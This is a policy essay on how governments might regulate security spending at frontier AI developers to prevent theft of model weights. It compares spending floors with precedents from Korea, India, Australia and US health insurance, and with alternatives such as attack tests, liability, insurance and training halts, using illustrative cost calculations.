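Financial firms reported 31 hacking incidents between 2020 and September 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *[2025 Audit] 30 Billion Won in Damages from Hacking and IT Failures* (2025). In roughly six weeks from late September 2026, intruders breached 37 financial firms. *이억원 금융위원장 “금융사 CEO, 비상대응반 즉시 꾸려라”…580곳 보안 전수점검 극약처방* (류, Electronic Times, 2026) adds that the regulator began checking about 580 firms. Hackers had acquired much better AI tools by then, so it would be wrong to blame the increase on the end of the quota.

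The looser approach had still disappointed the authorities. Libatique's *Korea watchdog presses firms to raise lagging cybersecurity budgets* reports that the head of the Financial Supervisory Service, which inspects Korean financial firms, called companies' security investment "extremely low" at his first press briefing. Digital Today reports that the Service also wanted to correct its own reliance on acting after incidents.

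But the rule the regulator drafted in November 2026 is about inspections. 도 (2026), in *대형 금융사 보안 취약 점검 연 2회 확대⋯이달부터 조기 시행*, sets out its main parts:

- Firms with assets of at least 2 trillion won and at least 300 employees would have their systems checked for weaknesses every half-year instead of every year, by the industry's security institute or a private security company, for example.
- The checks would cover every system connected to the firm's electronic finance infrastructure, even indirectly. Until now they had sometimes left out minor office systems, which tend to be the worst protected.
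- Every financial firm would have to list its IT equipment, rank it by importance and name a person responsible for it.
- The regulator could demand extra checks in an emergency, for instance when somebody finds a serious flaw in widely used software.

The regulator hopes to bring the rule into force in early 2027 and has asked large firms to start the wider and more frequent checks voluntarily before then. The rule's list of systems and duty to check all of them are close to what a good auditor would start with at an AI developer. A country with nearly a decade's experience of a budget quota chose these requirements first.

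Korean experts disagree about what else would help. The security professor Yeom Heung-youl argues in *탈탈 털려야 보인다… 금융사 보안의 민낯*, a report in the newspaper Seoul Shinmun (김, 2026), that financial firms should publish what they spend on security, so that they compete to spend more. The law exempts them from the disclosure that other companies must make. Lim Jong-in, of another university, thinks firms that only comply with existing rules are bound to lose to attackers whose AI keeps improving, and wants them to treat security as a way to win customers.

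### Budgets that banks did not spend

The 5-5-7 rule applied to security budgets, not actual spending. Eight Korean banks raised their security budgets every year after 2023 but spent a falling share of them, according to 황 (2026), in *은행들 “사이버 위협 대응” 말뿐… 예산만 배정, 집행은 뒷전*, also in Seoul Shinmun. The last column is the product of the other two.

| Year | Security budgets of eight banks | Share spent | Amount spent |
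|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 328.2 billion won | 74.5% | about 245 billion won |
| 2024 | 374.5 billion won | 70.8% | about 265 billion won |
| 2025 | 397.8 billion won | 69.0% | about 274 billion won |

Budgets grew by 21 per cent over the two years and spending by 12 per cent. Woori Bank budgeted about 79 billion won for 2025 and spent 42 billion, while Hana Bank budgeted 53 billion and spent all of it. A regulator comparing budgets would have ranked Woori above Hana, although Hana spent more.

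The banks told the newspaper that long projects had pushed some spending into the next year. This is a reasonable explanation for any one year, and a test over three years would allow for it. It is less convincing when the share of the budget spent falls two years running, since delayed projects should eventually show up as higher spending. *박성훈 "해킹 논란 속 금융사 보안예산 69.6%집행"* reports a similar rate, 69.6 per cent, for the 20 financial firms with the most system failures, and sensibly warns against treating unspent money as the cause of any particular hack.

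Published figures differ even on the size of a single bank's security budget. The same article puts KB Kookmin Bank's 2025 budget at 67.6 billion won, while 유 puts it at 43.3 billion in *개인정보 유출 과징금 ‘3배’ 뛰고 CEO 책임까지…금융권 ‘조단위 과징금’ 공포*. The two figures probably rest on different definitions, and a bank near a legal minimum would naturally prefer the definition that gives the higher figure, here 56 per cent higher.

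Although these unspent budgets date from after the quota ended, they show how easily a firm could have evaded it by budgeting money and not spending it. A fairly simple fix for AI developers is for the law to count only money they have paid for work they have received, and to have an auditor check the payments.

Korea now also rewards security investment without fixing an amount. Since September 2026, a company responsible for the gravest leaks of personal data has faced a fine of up to 10 per cent of the related sales, up from 3 per cent. The fine can be reduced by up to 40 per cent if the company has kept investing money, staff and equipment in data protection. This avoids forcing companies to buy something useless, but it gives them a reason to classify other spending as data protection in order to reduce a very large fine.

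### Targets in Israel and China

Another well-known figure for security spending comes from Israel, where the government decided in 2015 that its ministries should put at least 8 per cent of their IT budgets into cyber defence. This was an instruction from a government to its own departments rather than a legal duty on companies. If a ministry falls short, the cabinet can move money or replace people without having to deal with a company and its shareholders.

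In July 2021, China's industry ministry published a draft plan for the cybersecurity industry with a target for telecommunications and other key sectors to spend 10 per cent of their IT investment on cybersecurity by 2023. The target applied to whole sectors, and the draft set no minimum for individual companies and no penalty for falling short. The plan was also partly meant to create demand for Chinese security firms. A percentage target suits that purpose because the firms earn the same whether or not their products are useful.

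Governments have set similar security spending targets, between 7 and 10 per cent of IT spending, for quite different institutions. Neither target is evidence for or against a binding minimum for private developers.

### Whether security investment prevented breaches in hospitals

A spending floor helps only if the money improves security, as the Gordon–Loeb model assumes it does. Two studies tested this assumption in American hospitals, which by law must have certain protections for patient data, and reached rather different conclusions.

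*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) distinguishes investments that an organisation made before suffering a breach from those it made in response to one. The sample covered 2,386 hospitals over five years, according to Johnson's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* Kwon and Johnson used a Cox hazard model, which estimates how much a factor raises or lowers the rate at which organisations suffer breaches.

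The main analysis counted security tools such as firewalls and encryption. A second analysis, done as a check, estimated what the tools cost, using prices from industry reports scaled by the size of the organisation. A firewall, for example, was priced at $118 per user over three years. This is closer to what a spending floor would measure, although it relies on estimated prices rather than the hospitals' own accounts. In the second analysis, each additional unit of investment before a breach was associated with a 4 per cent lower failure rate. Investment after a breach had no detectable effect.

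Kwon and Johnson then looked at organisations under outside pressure from a law. There, the benefit of early investment almost disappeared:

0.960 × 1.032 ≈ 0.991

The first number is the effect of a unit of early investment without the law, and the second is the change in that effect when the law applied. Multiplied together, they give a failure rate about 1 per cent lower with the law, compared with 4 per cent lower without it. Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, a student's account of the study, gives a possible reason, which is that organisations under a mandate try to satisfy it and do not analyse their own threats.

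Although this looks bad for spending floors, the same model links the law itself to a failure rate about 79 per cent lower for an organisation that had made no such investment. If that figure is even roughly right, organisations under legal pressure were safer overall, and the law worked through something other than the amount they invested, perhaps because managers paid more attention or staff became more careful. The estimates cannot show which explanation is right.

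Angst, Block and colleagues studied a larger sample in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017), which covered 938 breaches and grew from 3,998 hospitals in 2005 to 5,882 in 2013. Each additional security technology was associated with about 40 per cent higher odds of a breach at the start of the period, and the gap did not shrink afterwards. They had expected hospitals with more security technology to suffer fewer breaches.

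They explain this by dividing hospitals into two groups. "Substantive" adopters build security into their daily work, while "symbolic" adopters buy it mainly to look respectable. In the symbolic group, the odds of a breach rose by about 6 per cent more a year for every additional technology. The substantive group showed no statistically clear rise. Small, old, for-profit and religious hospitals were more likely to be symbolic adopters, and teaching hospitals were more likely to be substantive ones.

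However, nobody observed how seriously any hospital took security. Angst and colleagues used a statistical procedure to sort the hospitals into two groups by their pattern of breaches over time, then interpreted the groups as symbolic and substantive adopters. The "symbolic" hospitals therefore had more breaches partly because of how the procedure formed the groups. A small, old hospital might also have more breaches because it cannot afford good staff, rather than because it is insincere about security.

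### What the hospital studies can show about cause

Neither study randomly assigned hospitals to invest more. Kwon and Johnson corrected statistically for organisations choosing when to invest, but a hospital that buys protection before it has to is probably well run in other ways, and no correction completely removes that difference. Angst and colleagues compared investment in one year with breaches in another to test whether breaches were causing the investment, and their results hardly changed. They could not rule out that hospitals with more security technology were also better at noticing breaches, and they cite an estimate that only one breach in ten is ever discovered.

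The two studies differ even on how many hospitals had a breach from 2005 to 2010. Kwon and Johnson found 234 and Angst and colleagues found 515. The gap seems to arise mainly because Angst and colleagues counted every hospital in a group when its parent company had a breach. Both samples contain so few breaches that such a choice could easily affect the results.

Both studies also measured technology more than money. Angst and colleagues, for example, gave antivirus software the same weight as an iris scanner. A legislator therefore cannot use the hospital evidence to estimate how much protection another million dollars buys. The evidence does support the more modest conclusion that the same purchase can be worth much less to an organisation that has no interest in using it. *Where is IT in Information Security?*, which followed 260 listed American companies for eight years, similarly concludes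 that investment in security measures may not prevent breaches unless people in the company are also more aware of the threats.

Unlike the hospitals in the symbolic group, frontier AI developers are young and technically skilled, and their engineers could integrate almost any tool, so some of the required money would probably be well spent. But the last few million dollars that a floor adds are by definition money the developer had decided not to spend, which makes it like a hospital buying under pressure. A floor that lets a reluctant developer choose what to buy will probably produce less protection per dollar than the developer's voluntary spending did. The illustrative calculations assume equal value, so they are too favourable to floors in this respect.

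*Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) followed up on hospitals that had formally attested to meeting federal requirements for electronic records, and found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by insiders. Such breaches are among the most serious for an AI developer whose weights an employee could copy.

### Companies below the line and above it

India has run the largest experiment in requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their profits. Since 2014, large companies have had to spend at least 2 per cent of their average net profit over the previous three years on corporate social responsibility, such as schools or clean water. The law applies to any company with a net worth of at least 5 billion rupees, sales of at least 10 billion or a yearly profit of at least 50 million. At first, a company that spent less than the minimum only had to explain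 why.

In a study published in 2018, the law professors Dhammika Dharmapala and Vikramaditya Khanna compared companies that the law covered with similar ones that it did not. Companies that had been spending less than 2 per cent spent more once the law applied, even though they could have written an explanation instead. Large companies that had been spending more than 2 per cent cut back.

The second result is more worrying for AI security. A likely reason is that voluntary giving had shown customers and officials that a company was unusually responsible. Once every large company had to spend, giving was weaker evidence of responsibility, and nobody could criticise a company for spending only 2 per cent. A company that had been giving 4 per cent could then halve its spending and still comply.

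A careful AI developer might do the same, although it has a selfish reason to protect its weights that an Indian manufacturer does not have for building schools. In the running example, that reason is enough to justify $34.7 million of security a year, and the developer would not spend less than that whatever the floor. But if a developer spends the full $90 million because its customers and staff expect it to, and the law then declares $50 million sufficient, it may feel able to drop to $50 million. The $40 million cut would come entirely from spending that protects other people.

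In the example, the total cost to society falls by about $42 million when a careless developer raises its spending from $34.7 million to $50 million, and rises by about $27 million when a careful one cuts its spending from $90 million to $50 million. A floor would therefore lower the total cost if there were one developer of each kind, but two careful developers cutting back would outweigh one careless developer's improvement. With a handful of companies, a regulator could estimate the net effect in advance by asking each one confidentially what it spends.

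Publishing each developer's spending would make the drop less attractive, because customers could see who had cut back. The law could also avoid describing the minimum as adequate, which would matter if a court later had to decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care.

Since 2021, a company in India that does not spend the required amount must pay the unspent money into a public fund, or into a special account if it belongs to a project already under way. If the company does neither, the penalty is twice the amount due or 10 million rupees, whichever is *less*, so a company that owes 1 billion rupees faces a maximum penalty of 1 per cent of what it owes. A legislator who wants to fine AI developers a multiple of their shortfall should leave out the cap.

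### Australia's training levy

Between 1990 and 1994 Australia required employers with a payroll above A$200,000 to spend a minimum share of it on training, at first 1 per cent and later 1.5 per cent. An employer that spent less had to pay the difference to the tax office. The government suspended the scheme in 1994 and abolished it two years later.

Official surveys suggest that employers' spending on training rose from about 2.6 per cent of pay in 1990 to 2.9 per cent in 1993, and fell back to about 2.5 per cent by 1996. The scheme could explain this timing, but so could the recession of the early 1990s, because training takes up a larger share of pay when companies hold down wages or hire fewer people.

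Average spending on training was well above the legal minimum from the beginning, so the minimum was not binding for most of the money spent. Many employers had to document training they were already providing, and they complained about the paperwork. Critics also told of companies recording conferences at pleasant resorts as training, though these anecdotes do not show how common the practice was.

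A floor on AI security spending could easily repeat this mistake, for instance if it were set at one per cent of the cost of the final training run. A regulator with ten developers would have less excuse than the Australian government, which dealt with thousands of employers, because it can find out what each developer already spends before choosing the rate.

The Australian option of paying any shortfall instead of spending the required amount has some appeal for AI. A developer that cannot find good testers this year could pay into a fund that trains more of them, which is better than hiring bad ones. But a rich developer could also pay to avoid the inconvenience of better security, leaving its weights as easy to steal as before.

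### When a floor makes it cheap to pay more

The 2010 Affordable Care Act requires American health insurers to spend at least 80 per cent of premiums on medical claims and improvements in the quality of care, or 85 per cent for policies sold to large employers. Insurers that fall short must refund the difference to customers. Congress hoped that insurers with high profit margins would lower their premiums.

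An insurer can also comply by letting its claims rise. Suppose it collects $100 million in premiums and pays $75 million in claims. Under the 80 per cent rule it owes its customers $5 million, but if its claims rise to $80 million, it owes nothing. It loses the $5 million either way, so it has little reason to argue when a hospital asks for more money.

In a 2019 paper, the economists Steve Cicala, Ethan Lieber and Victoria Marone compared insurers that had been below the threshold before the rule with those that already met it. The further below the threshold an insurer had been, the more its medical claims rose, almost dollar for dollar. Claims rose by about 7 per cent in the individual market and 2 per cent in the group market, and premiums did not change.

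So insurers met the target, but the public did not get the benefit it expected. Some of the extra money may have paid for useful treatment. The study is still the clearest evidence that a company will meet a required ratio in whichever way costs it least, which may not be the way legislators intended.

The comparison with AI developers is imperfect, because the American rule limits an insurer's margin and a security floor would not limit a developer's. A developer also gains from better security, whereas an insurer gains little from higher claims. If a floor makes the illustrative developer spend another $15.3 million, and it spends the money well, its own expected loss from theft falls by $11.4 million, or about 75 cents for every extra dollar. It therefore still has good reason to refuse an inflated price or a useless product.

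That reason weakens as the floor rises. Raising spending from $50 million to $200 million reduces the developer's own expected loss by only about $24 million, or 16 cents per extra dollar. A developer at that level would care mostly about proving it had spent the money. Its suppliers would know this, and they would also know the legal minimum, because the law would be public. Since so few people can test a frontier developer's defences, higher fees would probably absorb a good part of the money. A high floor is therefore more likely than a low one to have the same result as the insurers' rule.

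Insurers also had some freedom over what they counted as quality improvement. In 2022 the federal agency that oversees the rule tightened its definitions because some insurers had been counting general overheads, as well as bonuses to doctors and hospitals that had no clear connection with quality. The rule was then more than ten years old, and the agency had been examining insurers' reports for most of that time. Relabelling evidently continues even after insurers have had time to learn the definitions.

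With only a few AI developers to supervise, a regulator could read each company's accounts much more closely than insurance regulators can, but it would find it harder to learn whether the spending floor was working. Dharmapala and Khanna could compare Indian companies on either side of a legal threshold, and Cicala and his colleagues could compare insurers at many different distances from the threshold they had to meet. Five or ten developers, all under the same rule and changing their systems every few months, allow no such comparison. Spending figures would show whether the developers had complied. To find out whether their models had become harder to steal, the regulator would need something like the same break-in test at each company before and after the rule took effect.

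## Requiring a result instead of a budget

If a regulator needs a break-in test to tell whether a spending minimum has worked, the law could drop the minimum and require developers to pass the test. Whether that would be better depends mostly on how well anyone can measure security.

### When each kind of rule works

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a company's work they govern. A management-based rule governs planning. A technology rule governs the company's actions by naming the equipment or steps it must use. An outcome-based rule, which they call a performance standard, governs the results.

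An outcome-based requirement works well when the government can measure the result cheaply, because each company can find the least expensive way to achieve that result. A rule that requires a specific technology works well when companies are similar and their technology stays the same for years. If neither situation applies, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for a management-based requirement.

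One of their examples is meat inspection. Inspectors who looked at and smelled carcasses could not detect bacteria, laboratories could test only a few samples, and some meat had to leave the plant before the results came back. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore ordered meat plants to identify the points where they could control contamination, set a limit for each one, and keep records of their checks. The department still tests samples for *E. coli* and *Salmonella* to supplement those checks.

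Model theft is harder to measure than bacteria. In the running example, a developer that spends $34.7 million on security has about a 95.5 per cent chance of getting through a year without a theft, and one that spends $90 million has a 98 per cent chance. A regulator can barely tell the two apart from a single year without a theft. A thief may also leave no trace, and a developer cannot recall stolen weights the way a meat plant can recall a bad batch.

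Frontier developers are few and use similar chips, so a rule requiring specific technology could cover some basics, such as two-factor authentication. Otherwise, their systems differ and change every few months. Mitch and colleagues give an example from chemical security, where a rule requiring a fence would make little sense for a single laboratory building on an open university campus. Similarly, it would make little sense to require the same physical safeguards of a developer that keeps its weights in one building and a developer that copies them to its customers' data centres.

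In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) extend the argument to all AI and consider fixed barriers unrealistic because AI is too varied for prescriptive rules (Society for Risk Analysis, *The Future of AI Regulation*, 2025). That reason is more convincing for AI's thousands of uses than for the servers of ten companies, but the speed of change still favours flexible rules. For model weights, Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning suggests a management-based requirement with some technical basics and attack tests added, much like the rules for meat.

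They also allow a regulator to treat a result as measured if it can calculate the result from inputs. For instance, a regulator can estimate carbon dioxide emissions from the amount of fuel burned, without a detector on every chimney. A spending floor would be justified in the same way if spending predicted security that reliably, but the evidence from hospitals and Lotte Card suggests that it does not.

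### Making companies look for problems

A management-based requirement can discourage a company from studying its own risks. Coglianese and Lazer imagine a study with a 10 per cent chance of finding a change that saves the company $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the company will do the study if it costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that the study uncovers a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator would force the company to spend $2 million on it:

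0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000

If a law made AI developers repair every weakness they found but didn't make them search, they could be better off not looking, and more weaknesses could go undiscovered. The regulator therefore has to check both the search and the repairs.

Requiring only a plan can be enough when the plan serves the company's own interests. Massachusetts makes large users of toxic chemicals plan how to use less but does not make them carry out the plan. In one survey, about 80 per cent of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects identified. Developers would probably adopt cheap security measures in the same way, but they have less reason to adopt expensive ones that mainly protect other people.

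### Requiring a security level

The law could specify which attackers a developer's protections must withstand. Mitch and colleagues suggest requiring the riskiest developers to prevent sophisticated state hackers from reaching, copying or altering their weights. Nobody can directly observe whether the protections would hold, so in practice the regulator relies on an auditor's opinion, which Mitch and colleagues concede is subjective.

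The public bears most of the loss if the auditor is too lenient, and the developer pays for protection that is not worth its cost if the auditor is too strict. A developer can exploit a vague standard by interpreting it narrowly or by offering its own word as proof. The US Defense Department once let contractors certify their own compliance with its security rules. Auditors who checked a sample in 2019 found gaps including missing multifactor login.

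Somebody also has to keep a standard up to date. According to Mitch and colleagues, the department that oversaw security at American chemical plants did not update its cybersecurity guidance for more than ten years. Guidance on protecting model weights would go out of date much sooner.

### Passing an attack test

In an attack test, a team with a set amount of time and help tries to copy a worthless file that stands in for the weights. Everybody can see whether the team succeeds, so the result does not depend on an auditor's opinion.

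Suppose the testers get so much inside help that they are ten times as likely to succeed as a real thief. They then beat the developer that spends $34.7 million about 45 per cent of the time, and the one that spends $90 million 20 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the developer pays a fine of $400 million whenever the testers succeed. In millions of dollars, its expected yearly cost is its security spending, its own expected loss from theft and the expected fine:

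z + 1,000 × S + 400 × 10S = z + 5,000 × S

This equals the total cost to society, so the developer would spend $90 million without being ordered to. Because the testers succeed ten times as often as thieves, the fine can be as low as a tenth of the $4 billion that a theft costs other people.

The developer bears much of the cost of test error. Even when it spends exactly the right amount, it fails one test in five and pays an average of $80 million a year in fines. Four tests a year, with a $100 million fine for each failure, would give it the same incentive and make its costs depend less on luck.

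A developer could game the test by guarding the worthless file better than the real weights, or by restricting access during the weeks when it expects an attack. The test may also be poor. Mitch and colleagues cite a study of the tools used to scan companies that handle payment cards. Some of the tools missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious flaws received certificates. Mitch and colleagues also sketch a government-run scheme in which testers from the National Security Agency or CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, could test developers' security by attacking it, a service they already provide free to defence contractors.

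### Paying for the harm after a theft

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm from a theft whether or not it was careless, so no official has to decide how much security is enough. In the example, a developer that knew it would have to pay the full $4 billion would spend $90 million on security.

That result requires victims to discover every theft and trace it to the right developer. If they manage this for only one theft in four, the developer expects to pay others an average of $1 billion per theft. Adding its own loss of $1 billion, its best spending is

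best z = (√(0.1 × 0.2 × 2,000) − 1) / 0.1 ≈ 53.2

Courts could make up for undiscovered thefts by multiplying damages by four, but many developers could not pay $16 billion, and a larger award makes no difference to a company that is already bankrupt. Coglianese and Lazer note that liability alone sometimes gives companies too little incentive, especially over pollution. Stolen weights, like pollution, may harm many people who cannot easily tell where the harm came from, and these victims bear the loss themselves if they cannot prove its source or the developer cannot pay.

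Heavy penalties after a breach also reward a developer for not noticing one. A company that keeps few logs has less evidence of a theft to disclose, and its victims have less to use in court. The law could require detailed logs and reduce damages for developers that report a breach promptly. An auditor would then have to check the logs, so liability would not remove the need for inspection.

### Compulsory insurance

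Compulsory insurance makes sure somebody can pay. If a policy covered the whole $4 billion and the insurer charged exactly the expected loss, the premium would be about $179 million for a developer that spends $34.7 million on security and $80 million for one that spends $90 million. Spending another $55 million would therefore save about $99 million in premiums.

An insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk, so it has a better reason than an audit firm to inspect carefully, at least when thefts come to light. However, insurers have no record of past thefts from which to calculate a premium. An insurer that could not tell careful developers from careless ones would have to charge them much the same, and the premium would then give neither group a reason to improve.

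Developers could also buy policies that cover little, such as ones that exclude attacks by foreign states. Brundage and colleagues report that insurers have asked governments about excluding AI risks. The paper recommends that governments decide quickly and that public buyers insist that frontier companies have explicit cover for such risks. Two of its contributors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which would presumably benefit.

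Nobody makes a claim for a theft that goes undiscovered, so premiums would reflect the losses that victims could prove, which may be a small part of the harm.

### Stopping training until security improves

A regulator could bar a developer from training more powerful models until it meets a security standard. After the November 2026 elections, Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, proposed that Congress require companies to stop the theft of model weights before they continue training. He speculates that the Chinese government may already be stealing them.

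Mitch and colleagues would use a halt more sparingly, for severe or repeated violations. Their regulator would normally start by giving the developer a list of repairs, with perhaps 30 days to fix critical failures and 90 days to fix moderate ones. Fines for critical violations might start at $10 million and rise by $5 million a day.

A halt would be a much stronger threat than such fines. The illustrative developer's research computing costs $5 billion a year, or about $13.7 million a day. If the developer could not use the chips for anything else, a 30-day halt would waste about $411 million, not counting the advantage to its rivals. Developers avoid good security mainly because it slows their research. The threat of a halt addresses this directly, because a developer that refused to slow down a little for security would risk having to stop.

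Officials would still need an audit or a test to decide whether a developer meets the standard, with the same errors as before but more serious consequences. A careful developer that failed a test by bad luck could lose months, so officials would hesitate to fail anyone, and testers would feel pressure to pass a company on which much of the economy depended. A developer could also rush to finish a large training run before the test, describe new training as a minor adjustment to an old model, or move the work to an affiliate abroad.

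### Why measuring one task can harm another

Any rule that rewards what a regulator can measure may draw effort away from what it can't. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when this happens. Their argument, in a simple form, runs as follows:

1. An employer wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure only one of them.
2. The worker's attention is limited, so more work on one task makes work on the other harder.
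3. On a fixed wage, the worker is willing to do a certain amount and to divide it as the employer asks.
4. If the employer pays a bonus for the measured task, the worker moves attention to it from the unmeasured one.

In their best-known example, teachers paid according to pupils' test scores may teach the tested skills and neglect curiosity and clear writing.

When the employer can measure the first task exactly, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus on it reduces to

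best bonus = value of an extra hour on the measured task − d × value of an hour on the unmeasured task

where d is the number of hours the unmeasured task loses for every hour the measured one gains. Suppose an extra hour spent preparing for an attack test is worth $100 to the public, an hour spent looking for forgotten copies of the weights is worth $300, and d is a half. The best bonus is 100 − 150 = −$50, so the employer should pay none at all, even though preparing for the test is useful. If d is a quarter, the best bonus is $25. If the two tasks help each other, d is negative and the bonus should exceed $100.

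In an extreme case, any effort the worker puts into one task is taken from the other, and the job is worthless if the worker neglects the unmeasured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract then contains no bonus. They use this to explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time, since a hurried builder may do bad work that the owner cannot easily judge.

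A spending floor measures whether a developer records enough qualifying spending, not whether it chooses useful protections or accepts slower research for the sake of security. A security chief who has to find another $15.3 million in qualifying invoices by December has less time to work out which engineers need access to the model weights.

A developer facing a pass-or-fail test concentrates on the attacks that testers are likely to try. Testers can't bribe employees or threaten their families, so protecting against those methods doesn't help the developer pass. A developer that is confident of passing also has nothing to gain from improving further.

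The theory applies less strongly to a company than to a single teacher, because a company can hire more people. But it cannot quickly hire people who already know its systems, and its managers have limited attention. A developer also owns its weights and loses money if somebody steals them. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that strong rewards for one task do less damage when the worker owns the asset that the other task protects. In the example, the developer bears only a fifth of the total loss, so ownership reduces the damage only partly.

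They also suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. For a developer, this would mean separating the staff who prepare for audits from those who look for unknown weaknesses. Another remedy, when an employer cannot measure an important task, is to restrict the activities that compete with it. A halt to training does this, because engineers who cannot start a new training run have more time to fix existing systems.

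### The best case for a spending floor

A legislature could enact a spending floor before experts agree on what good security is. In 2025, Mitch and colleagues described the security standards for AI as underdeveloped, and a law that depends on an agreed standard may be delayed for years. Ordinary accountants could do most of the work of checking compliance with a spending floor, leaving the few people capable of testing a frontier developer's security free to do that testing.

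A spending floor would also give testing firms a reason to grow. A firm will hesitate to train specialists for two years if its customers may cancel when money is short. If the law requires ten developers to spend a combined $500 million or more a year on security, the firm can expect steady demand.

The strongest argument for a spending floor is that it protects the security budget when a rival releases a better model. Managers then want every engineer and every chip for research, and the security chief has to defend a budget whose benefits nobody can see. With a floor, no one has to defend spending up to the legal minimum, and rivals cannot gain an advantage by cutting below it. A floor also reduces the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, because managers who may not use the required money for research have less to lose by spending it on something useful.

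### The best case against it

A minimum spending rule gives developers credit for how much they spend on security. Suppose one developer pays $10 million for a monitoring system and another has an engineer who builds an equally good one for $1 million. The second developer has done better, but under the rule it has to find another $9 million to spend. Such a company has little reason to look for cheaper protection, and its suppliers have little reason to offer it.

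A spending floor also doesn't account for skill. A developer that gives 20 people access to its weights may be safer than one that gives 2,000 people access and pays for elaborate monitoring, even though the first spends less on security.

Managers may also treat the minimum as the right amount, as some large Indian companies apparently did. A security chief who asks for more would then have to explain why the legislature's figure is too low.

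These objections grow more serious with time. In the first year or two, when there may be no agreed standard and few testers, a modest spending minimum could do more good than an outcome-based requirement that nobody can enforce. Once a regulator can run good tests, it has little reason to keep judging developers by how much they spend.

### Combining budgets with results

The illustrative developer shows how some mixtures would work. In these calculations, testers are again ten times as likely to succeed as a real thief.

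Suppose a developer must spend at least $90 million on security, but is exempt for the next year if it passes independent tests. The exemption is worth about $31 million to the developer, because it gains less from extra security than it spends on it. If passing one test were enough, a developer spending only $34.7 million would have a 55 per cent chance of qualifying. If it had to pass three tests by different teams, and the results were independent, the chance would fall to about 17 per cent.

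A developer that spends $90 million would pass all three tests only 51 per cent of the time, but this does little harm, since failing only means it must keep spending what it already spends. The tests can therefore be much stricter than they could be if failure led to a fine or a halt. Passing would also let the skilled developer that built its own monitoring system avoid buying things it does not need. The exemption has to expire, because otherwise the developer could pass and then cut its security.

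The law could set a spending minimum only for outside testing. It could require $10 million a year of tests by approved firms, which is 0.2 per cent of what the developer spends on research computing, and set no minimum for the rest of the security budget. The invoices are easy to check, and testing firms would get steady work, though fees may rise while testers are scarce.

In the model, the developer would not cut other protections even if the tests were useless, because $34.7 million of useful security still pays for itself. A real security department with a fixed budget might have to cut something to pay for the tests. The larger danger is that the developer buys easy tests or ignores the results, so the regulator should choose the testers and require the developer to fix the problems they find.

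A developer could instead have to publish its security spending under a common definition, without having to meet a minimum. Coglianese and Lazer treat disclosure as a simple form of management-based requirement when its purpose is to make managers pay attention. The illustrative developer would report that it spends about 0.5 per cent of its research budget on security. If a rival reported more than twice that, some customers might leave. Raising its spending to $90 million would be worthwhile if staying at $34.7 million would lose it more than $31 million in profit, which is about 0.15 per cent of its revenue.

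Publishing security spending figures costs little, and a regulator could use them to check whether a proposed minimum would make any developer spend more. But customers would still be comparing spending, which developers can inflate by relabelling other costs as security and which doesn't reflect how skilfully the money is used. Customers also may not care about the harm a stolen model does to strangers.

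**A budget that rises after each failed test.** Suppose the developer's required budget starts at $34.7 million, rises by $20 million after each failed test and falls by $5 million after each clean one. At $90 million, the developer fails a fifth of its tests, so the increases and decreases balance:

0.2 × $20 million = 0.8 × $5 million

The required budget tends to rise when it is below $90 million and fall when it is above. The regulator doesn't need to know that this is the right amount, but it must know how often a well-protected developer should fail the test, which is nearly as hard to work out. The adjustment is also slow. If the developer never spent more than it had to, its required budget after five yearly tests would average about $56 million. Testing every three months would speed up the adjustment, if there were enough testers.

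The floor with an exemption seems the most useful of the four, because it can start before good tests exist and matters less as they improve. Publication should come first, since it costs little and would help a regulator set the floor.

The table compares these designs with the simpler ones. The ratings are judgments, because nobody has tried most of the designs on AI developers. Mitch and colleagues could not determine which existing regimes in other industries produced the best security, because too little data is public.

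| Design | Measurability | Cost | Resistance to gaming | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending floor | Good for money, poor for security | Wasteful if too high | Low | Months to a year |
| Management-based requirement | Fair, by comparing plans with practice | Low to moderate | Low if developers set their own standard | About a year |
| Required security level | Fair, depends on an auditor's opinion | High for the strictest levels | Medium | Years, if no standard exists |
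| Attack test with fines | Good, but luck affects the result | Moderate, plus fines for bad luck | Medium | One to two years |
| Strict liability | Poor, covers only thefts that victims can trace | Low until a theft | Low, rewards not looking | Quick to pass, slow to take effect |
| Compulsory insurance | Poor until insurers have data | High premiums at first | Medium | Years |
| Halt to training | As good as the standard behind it | Very high if mistaken | Medium | Years for the standard, then immediate |
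| Floor that ends after three clean tests | Good | Moderate | Medium to high | Floor within a year, exemptions later |
| Floor for outside testing only | Good | Low | Medium, if the regulator picks the testers | About a year |
| Publication without a minimum | Good for money, poor for security | Very low | Low | Months to a year |
| Budget that rises after failed tests | Good over many tests | Moderate | Medium | Slow, unless tests are frequent |
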